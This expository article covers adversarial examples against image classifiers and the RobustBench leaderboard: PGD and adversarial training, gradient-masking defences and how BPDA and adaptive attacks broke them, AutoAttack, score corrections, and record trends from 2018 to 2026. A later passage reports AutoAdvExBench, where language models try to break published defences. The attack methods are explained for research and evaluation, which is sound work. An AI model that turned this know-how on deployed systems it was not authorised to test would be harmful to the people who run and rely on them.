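# Adversarial Robustness Leaderboards as a Long-Running Record of Machine Learning Safety Progress

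## Adversarial examples and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, which uses photographs, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) correctly labels a picture of a panda. An attacker then changes the colour values by amounts a person would not notice, and the classifier gives a different answer, often with high confidence. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build classifiers that resist such attacks. Since 2020, a public leaderboard called RobustBench has scored their attempts on the same test images and under the same limits on the attacker. Its entries go back to work presented in 2018.

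Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them that name. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and they reliably found changes that worked. Two findings suggested that the errors were more than ordinary fragility. One network kept 51% accuracy under heavy random noise but fell to 0% under far smaller adversarial changes. An image altered to fool one network also often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data.

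*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, in which small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Early guesses had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model can tell cats from dogs by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the model has 3,072 inputs. Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, and some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01. The attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

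The best attack is simple. Raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. Each product then moves the total the same way, by about 0.0003, and together they move it by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

With the signs reversed, the same change lowers the total by 0.96, so a picture that scored 0.5 for "cat" now scores −0.46 and is classified as "dog". In general, the shift is the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs. Larger images are therefore easier to attack, because the total shifts further even though each value changes no more than before.

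Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the total typically shifts by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than under the deliberate attack. This also explains why training on noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, and their attack still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

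Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, extends the linear recipe to deep networks. A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attack uses the gradient of the network's loss (the number that training reduces) with respect to each input value. The gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in that value raises the loss. The method then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

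The linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave between a normal image and its adversarial counterpart. It found that the two images did not lie in the same linear region, and that the networks were more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above is exact for a linear model but gives only an intuition for a deep one.

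### Threat models, budgets and the two accuracies

An attacker who may change an image without limit can always change the model's output, for example by replacing a cat with a dog. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only with a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes threat models in terms of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argues that without one, a claim to have defended a model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates under different threat models cannot be compared directly.

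RobustBench counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker and assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, which is called the white-box setting. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic and follows the practice in cryptography of assuming that the enemy knows the algorithm and only the key is secret. The attacker can change the input only up to a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

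Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by up to that amount. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, set the CIFAR budgets at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A change that uses the full l-infinity budget on every value has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, while an l2 attacker could change a single value by half its range.

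Three collections of images supply the tests.

- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, and 10,000 of these are for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 finer classes.
- ImageNet consists of much larger photographs, which the usual test sorts into 1,000 classes, and its l-infinity budget on RobustBench is 4/255.

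Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, where they were meant to exclude any change that alters what the picture shows. The budgets mostly do this, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where they fail.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacks the testers tried. A CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench that was trained with no defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

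Safety researchers care about robust accuracy because it measures worst-case behaviour, which an average hides. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing would rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails. A capable adversary searches for failures directly, and if it cannot find one, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not produce one either. They also treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance, since an adversary can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

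The case for using an l-infinity limit is that it is precise enough to measure, and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. But nobody expects real attackers to respect the limit, and a model can do well on the benchmark and still be easy to fool by other means.

### Training against the attacker

The most influential defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images afresh at each step and trains the model on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work adopted. For a training set of n images it reads:

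$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, xᵢ is the i-th training image and yᵢ is its correct label. L is the loss, δᵢ is the change the attacker adds to the image, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss on an image. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss for an image is very small, no allowed attack on that image succeeds, whatever method the attacker uses.

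Adversarial training adds an inner maximum that ordinary training lacks and that nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the fast gradient sign method in small steps with a correction after each. Their CIFAR-10 training used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. For example, a colour value that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

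1. The attacker picks a random starting point inside the allowed band, say 123, and does likewise for every other value in the image.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction that makes the model's error worse.
3. Each value moves by 2 in its direction. If the sign is positive, 123 becomes 125.
4. Any value that has left its band goes back to the nearest edge. This is the projection in the method's name.
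5. The attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. With the sign still positive, 125 becomes 127, then 129, which the projection returns to 128.

In symbols, for a single image x with label y, and with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

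PGD is stronger than the one-step method because it computes a new gradient at each step. A deep network is not linear across the whole band, so the direction that looked worst at the start may not be worst halfway along. Seven steps of 2 can move a value 14 levels, almost the full width of its band, so the attack has room to change direction.

After the attack, the developer updates the parameters on the altered images in the usual way. Under Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

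To test whether PGD gets stuck at weak attacks and misses much stronger ones, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly and had no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against the one-step method learned to resist that attack but showed no robustness to PGD.

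Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against their hardest attack, which reduces an undefended network to 0%. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, down from 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. They concluded that robust networks "may be within current reach". Seven years later, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 100%, while the best l-infinity robustness was just over 70%.

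### What an attack can show, and what a proof can

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. They note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently, even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore publish estimates that are either upper or lower bounds on the true value.

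Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness. If an attack finds an allowed change to an image that fools the model, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack finds none, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have been too weak. Images that a weak attack misses still count as successes for the defence, so the score can overstate true robustness but never understate it.

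In Mądry and colleagues' own tests, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. It scored 64.2% when the attacker could not see it and had to prepare the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy. RobustBench lists a version of their model with 87.14% clean accuracy at 44.04% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard runs on every entry. That is close enough to 45.8% to give some support to their conjecture about PGD.

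A certification method calculates how far the model's outputs could move across all allowed changes to an image. If the correct class still scores highest, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Some methods guarantee this only with a stated high probability. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. The calculations usually allow for more movement than can occur, so many images that are in fact safe fail, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

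For the linear cat-and-dog model the two bounds meet. The attack shifts the total by 0.96, the most that any change within the budget can, so a cat picture is provably safe if it scores above 0.96 and open to attack if it scores below, leaving aside colour values already at the end of their range. The bounds rarely meet for deep networks, but they come close for one RobustBench entry, a small network trained with certification in mind. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a gap of 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and for networks not trained this way the proven accuracy can be far below the true robust accuracy.

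Croce and colleagues rank models by attack results alone, so a network's published score can fall when someone devises a better attack but cannot rise.

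## How a defence's score is checked: standard attacks, tailored attacks and corrected results

Researchers often reported high robust accuracy for a new defence, and others soon attacked the same model and found that little of the robustness was real. This became a problem for the whole field because readers of a new paper could not tell whether its high score came from a good defence or a weak attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

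### Defences that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, except for two that came with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Each attack stayed within the threat model chosen by the defence's developers, so the failures can't be attributed to an attacker stronger than the defence was designed to resist.

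A defence causes gradient masking when it deprives attackers of a useful gradient but leaves the weakness in place. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, is an example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Because such a tiny change leaves the code the same, the gradient is zero and the attacks from the previous section have no direction to follow. But the attacker's budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is enough to raise 0.68 to 0.71, which turns the seventh digit into a one. If the attacker can find out which digits to flip, the network is as easy to fool as before.

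Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding by running the real network forwards, so that every attempt got its true result, and replacing the encoding's staircase function with a smooth ramp only when they computed the gradient. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The developers of thermometer encoding had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding plus adversarial training. BPDA cut these to 0% and 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone kept 47% in the same tests, so adding the encoding had made it worse. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

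Other defences masked the gradient with randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice helped little against the next. Its developers dismissed an attack over a much larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. A third group of defences passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or became extremely large during backpropagation. Accuracy for one of these, PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

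Only two of the nine defences withstood the attacks. They were adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, and a variant whose paper had claimed only modest robustness.

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see the model does better than one who can.
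- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its developers' own results. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Researchers then began to treat the five signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs miss some cases of masking, so passing the test does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

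### Attacks built for one defence

The obvious remedy was for developers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the newer defences were therefore sound. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

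Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for the field. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, whatever the result. Their attacks used only well-known techniques, so they attributed the failures to how developers tested their defences, not to a lack of tools.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the model's output jumps and the gradient at any point is valid only in a very small region around it. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained network with this feature. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image, which smoothed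 out the jumps and showed the overall slope. An attack that took 100 steps using this average reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Some failures were much harder to spot. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, and the system rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the developers "seemed to have done everything right" and expected the defence to hold. But the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when an attacker needs to fool only one, so it wasted most of the small change it was allowed to make to the image. Attacking one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other.

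A third defence, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other images before classifying it. Its developers tested it with an ineffective attack, which made several adversarial examples and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at each step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the defence, so nearly all of the claimed gain had come from the weak attack.

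No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for a leaderboard, which needs to apply the same test to every entry.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a compromise called AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run without expertise. They offered it as the minimum test for a new defence, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack.

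They first addressed PGD's fixed step size. The best size differs from model to model, and a developer who picks a poor one gets a score that overstates the model's robustness. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the budget (16 levels for CIFAR-10) to explore widely. At fixed checkpoints (steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100), it tests whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If they did not, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

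The other weak point was the loss. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a model's three highest scores for an image are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class on top, that class gets a probability of about 0.88 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers and leaves it exactly as easy to fool, but the probability is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. A network can therefore look robust merely because its scores are large.

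Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio:

$$\text{ratio loss} = \frac{w - c}{t_1 - t_3}$$

Here c is the score of the correct class, w is the best score among the wrong classes, and t₁ and t₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example the ratio is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The attack succeeds when the value rises above zero.

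AutoAttack combines four attacks and runs each one only on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong answer.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision instead of using up a fixed budget.
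4. Square Attack, which never looks at a gradient. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 attempts.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some model. For one CIFAR-10 network, whose developers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the ratio loss. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any image, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%.

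Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 existing models that used no randomness, with the same settings throughout. For 48 of them, the score was lower than in the original paper, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Of a further nine models that used randomness, seven lost more than 10 points. Several defences whose developers had claimed they were the best available scored well below Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017.

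These results are the best evidence that a standard test was worth having. They also show roughly how unreliable self-reported numbers were, since a free program with no tuning beat the developers' own attacks almost every time.

### What RobustBench lets in

RobustBench's rules follow from what AutoAttack can and cannot measure. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradient is zero across most inputs, for example because they round the colour values. Gradient attacks get nothing from them, and BPDA has to be adapted to each one by hand.
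- Classifiers with random elements. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, and because the answer to the same image can change from run to run, robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, such as those that clean an image step by step. Computing a gradient through the whole loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test. For now, the leaderboard covers only conventional networks that give one fixed answer per image, so it would leave out a randomised defence even if the defence worked. Most of the leading entries are forms of adversarial training.

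Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model using its developers' own AutoAttack score, but they mark the entry as unverified.

Two further features deal with models that satisfy the rules but still get too high a score from AutoAttack. First, AutoAttack raises a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients and runs after the gradient attacks, lowers the score by more than another 0.2 points. This is a numerical version of the second of Athalye and colleagues' five signs. Second, the table ranks models by a best-known column, which holds the lowest score from any accepted evaluation. Anyone may submit a stronger attack.

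### Four entries that fell

Most scores in the best-known column equal the AutoAttack score. In RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity attacks, 16 of 99 entries had a best-known score below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of these corrections were 0.13 points or less. A twelfth, of 0.37 points, came from the developers' own adaptive attack, and the other four were much larger.

| Entry | AutoAttack score | Best known score | Best known score of the model it builds on |
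|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all on DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | none listed |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a small operation to models that others had already trained adversarially. The operation is inserted before each activation function, the step that shapes a layer's output. When an internal feature's value is close to its average over the training images, the operation replaces the value with that average. It leaves other values unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but that an attacker can exploit them.

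The operation is also flat around the average, so its gradient is zero for every value it replaces. Amini and colleagues noted that this hinders training, so they added the operation after training. The zero gradient also hinders gradient attacks. When evaluators ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, the larger model's score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and the smaller model's fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

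MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.57 points over the original WideResNet-94-16 became a loss of 0.61 points, or 61 test images. The smaller model scored 2.13 points below its unmodified version. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the MeanSparse score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the unmodified network's 42.66%. All of these scores are upper bounds, so they do not prove that MeanSparse weakens a network, but in all three cases there is no longer evidence that it helps.

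The neural ODE entry builds on an earlier adversarially trained network and contains a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The evaluators corrected its score with existing techniques. They made adversarial examples on the earlier network and tried them on the new one, which together with AutoAttack lowered the score by more than seven points. If examples made on a model's predecessor fool the model more often than examples made on the model itself, the new part is probably interfering with the gradient.

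The score of the leaderboard's k-winners-take-all network has fallen in stages. Its developers reported 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. This case led Croce and colleagues to create the warning flag. Tramèr and colleagues found 0.16% for a different k-winners-take-all network, so the leaderboard mentions that figure in a note but does not use it for the ranking.

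The table flags the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries as potentially unreliable, but it does not flag the MeanSparse entry, which was the most consequential error in the table. The flag detects a masked gradient only when Square Attack can exploit the weakness that the gradient attacks missed, and Square Attack evidently could not do this on MeanSparse.

The correction changed the leader. MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 ranks first on CIFAR-10 in the AutoAttack column, at 75.28%, and Amini and colleagues announced it as a new record "in terms of AutoAttack accuracy". In the best-known column it ranks second, behind the unmodified network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which scores 73.71%. It also drops from first to second on CIFAR-100. Two papers can cite the same table correctly and name different winners, so anyone comparing state-of-the-art claims has to check which column each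 figure comes from.

### Who does the checking

People may design defences to suit a fixed test, knowingly or not. Amini and colleagues chose how wide a band around the average to flatten by trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gave the highest robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. This is a normal way to set a parameter, but if robustness is measured with gradient attacks, the search can favour a width that only blocks the gradient as readily as one that makes the model more robust, without anyone intending it. Croce and colleagues foresaw the general problem, which they call over-adaptation, and it is the main reason they ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

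A better standard test would help somewhat. Croce and Hein picked the combination of attacks in *AutoAttack* by hand, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that assembles such combinations automatically from the same component attacks. Croce and colleagues say they will switch to any standard attack that consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. But developers could adapt to any replacement too, because it would also be fixed.

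So the "best known" column depends on volunteers. An entry with no correction may be sound, or nobody may have tried hard to break it. Carlini and colleagues point out that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a flaw that defeats eight or ten defences together. Much of the effort also goes on getting old code to run. For their own collection, they found 211 suitable defence papers with public code but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

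Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could take over the job of breaking defences. It contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 that Google had rewritten as simple exercises for students. The model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images and must alter the images within the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The models worked through the four steps a human attacker would take: run the defence, make it possible to compute a gradient, try a one-step attack, then extend it to many steps.

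Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences and broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 of them running and obtained a gradient for 22, so most of its failures came before any attack began. When a defence masked its gradient, the model never correctly worked out how to get round the masking. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the real defences by the paper's main count (a caption gives 9), so the tidy exercises were a poor guide to how the models would cope with real research code.

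The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a weak guide to what current systems can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Tramèr and Carlini, who wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, both co-wrote *AutoAdvExBench*. The two positions are compatible because a language model might be able to study a new defence and change its approach, which a fixed program cannot do.

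If such systems became reliable, RobustBench could run its own adaptive attack on every entry instead of waiting for volunteers. But the leaderboard would need more thorough attacks than the benchmark requires. Under the benchmark's rule, an attack on MeanSparse with WideResNet-94-16 would have to push robust accuracy below 46.8% to succeed, yet the model lost first place after a correction of 2.18 points. Where the leading models are a point or two apart, attacks need to find the last few hundred images on which a model can be fooled.

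## The leaderboard record from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench lists each model's publication venue, so its best-known column can serve as a history of the field as well as a ranking. The tables below date each model by its conference or journal, or by the month of its preprint if RobustBench lists only that. The record for a year is the highest best-known score among models from that year or earlier. Six papers have held the year-end record on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

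The record starts with Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network is the only entry from 2018. Carmon and colleagues took the lead in 2019 with *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Gowal and colleagues overtook them in October 2020 with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and Rebuffi and colleagues followed in March 2021 with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Peng and colleagues set the next record in 2023 with *Robust Principles*, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the latest in 2024. All six used some kind of WideResNet, a convolutional network whose name gives its number of layers followed by a width multiplier.

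| Year | Best known robust accuracy | Gain in points | Network | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | | WideResNet-34-10 | Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.49 | WideResNet-28-10 | Carmon and colleagues |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.34 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.69 | WideResNet-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 2022 | no new record | | | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.51 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Peng and colleagues |
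| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.64 | WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2025–2026 | no entries | | | |

The best model from 2022 scored 65.79%, slightly below the 2020 record. At first, 2024 also seemed to have produced no new record. In an older copy of the table, which Carlini pasted into a prompt asking a language model for the best defence of each year, the best score for 2024 was 69.71%, lower than the 71.07% of 2023. RobustBench had not yet added Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

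The record history also depends on the column used. In the AutoAttack column, the neural ODE network from 2021 has 71.28%, so 2021 would show a large jump and 2023 would have no record. The best-known column uses that network's corrected score, so it does not show the jump.

### The pace, measured three ways

From 2018 to 2024 the record rose by 29.67 points, an average of 4.9 points a year. Counting from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 preprint instead of their 2018 conference paper would lower the average to 4.2.

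Most of the gains came early. With Gowal and colleagues' network, the record had risen by 21.83 of the total 29.67 points (74%) by October 2020. It rose by the remaining 7.84 points over the next four years.

Points are a slightly misleading unit, because the same gain means more when few failures are left. Going from 44% to 45% removes about 2% of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 91% removes 10% of them. Robust error corrects for this. It is the share of test images that a model gets wrong under attack, including those it gets wrong anyway, and it fell from 55.96% in 2018 to 26.29% in 2024. The number of times it halved is

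$$\log_2\frac{55.96}{26.29} \approx 1.09,$$

or just over one halving in six years. Leaving out the images that the models misclassify without any attack makes almost no difference: the remaining error fell from 43.10% to 19.97%, which is 1.11 halvings.

| | 2018 to 2020 | 2020 to 2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 21.83 | 7.84 | 29.67 |
| Points per year | 10.9 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
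| Share of the total gain | 74% | 26% | 100% |
| Halvings of robust error | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| Halvings per year | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Progress slowed after 2020 on both measures. The yearly gain in points fell by a factor of about 5.6 and the yearly rate of halving by a factor of about 3.8, so some of the apparent slowdown comes from measuring progress in points.

The average gain of two points a year after 2020 is also misleading, because the record barely moved for two years and then the models of 2023 and 2024 added 7.15 of the 7.84 points. Anyone who fitted a curve to the data at the end of 2022 would probably have concluded that the approach was nearly exhausted.

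### CIFAR-100, l2 attacks and ImageNet

RobustBench ranks models on three other tests of adversarial robustness. The CIFAR-100 scores come from RobustBench's own table. The scores for l2 attacks and ImageNet come from the collection of models that Croce and colleagues distribute, which omits a few models listed on the website. None of these tables has an entry from 2018.

| Year | CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 |
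|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.42% (WideResNet-28-10) | 69.24% (ResNet-50) | 29.22% (ResNet-50) |
| 2020 | 36.88% (WideResNet-70-16) | 80.53% (WideResNet-70-16) | 38.14% (WideResNet-50-2) |
| 2021 | no new record | 82.32% (WideResNet-70-16) | no entries |
| 2022 | no new record | no new record | 47.60% (XCiT-L12) |
| 2023 | 42.66% (WideResNet-70-16) | 84.97% (WideResNet-70-16) | 59.68% (Swin-L) |
| 2024 | no new record | no new record | no new record |

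A few papers account for most of the CIFAR records. Gowal and colleagues' October 2020 paper led all three CIFAR tables when it appeared, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) still leads CIFAR-100 and the l2 table. On ImageNet, *MIMIR*, a preprint from December 2023, leads by only 0.12 points over the runner-up, from February 2023, which has 59.56%. That gap is six images if the test set has 5,000 images, as in Croce and colleagues' example command for ImageNet.

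The three tables start in 2019 and their last records date from 2023, so the fairest comparison with the main CIFAR-10 table covers the same four years.

| Test | 2019 | 2023 | Gain in points | Share of gain reached in 2020 | Halvings of robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 59.53% | 71.07% | 11.54 | 55% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 69.24% | 84.97% | 15.73 | 72% | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 28.42% | 42.66% | 14.24 | 59% | 0.32 |
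| ImageNet, l-infinity | 29.22% | 59.68% | 30.46 | 29% | 0.81 |

On ImageNet, most of the progress came late. The record rose by about nine points in 2020, did not change in 2021, then rose by about nine points in 2022 and twelve in 2023. On CIFAR, by contrast, gains were fast at first and then slowed. The main CIFAR-10 table therefore leaves out the largest gain in these four years, the 2023 rise on ImageNet. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable, because the ImageNet attacker has half the budget per colour value and the number of classes differs.

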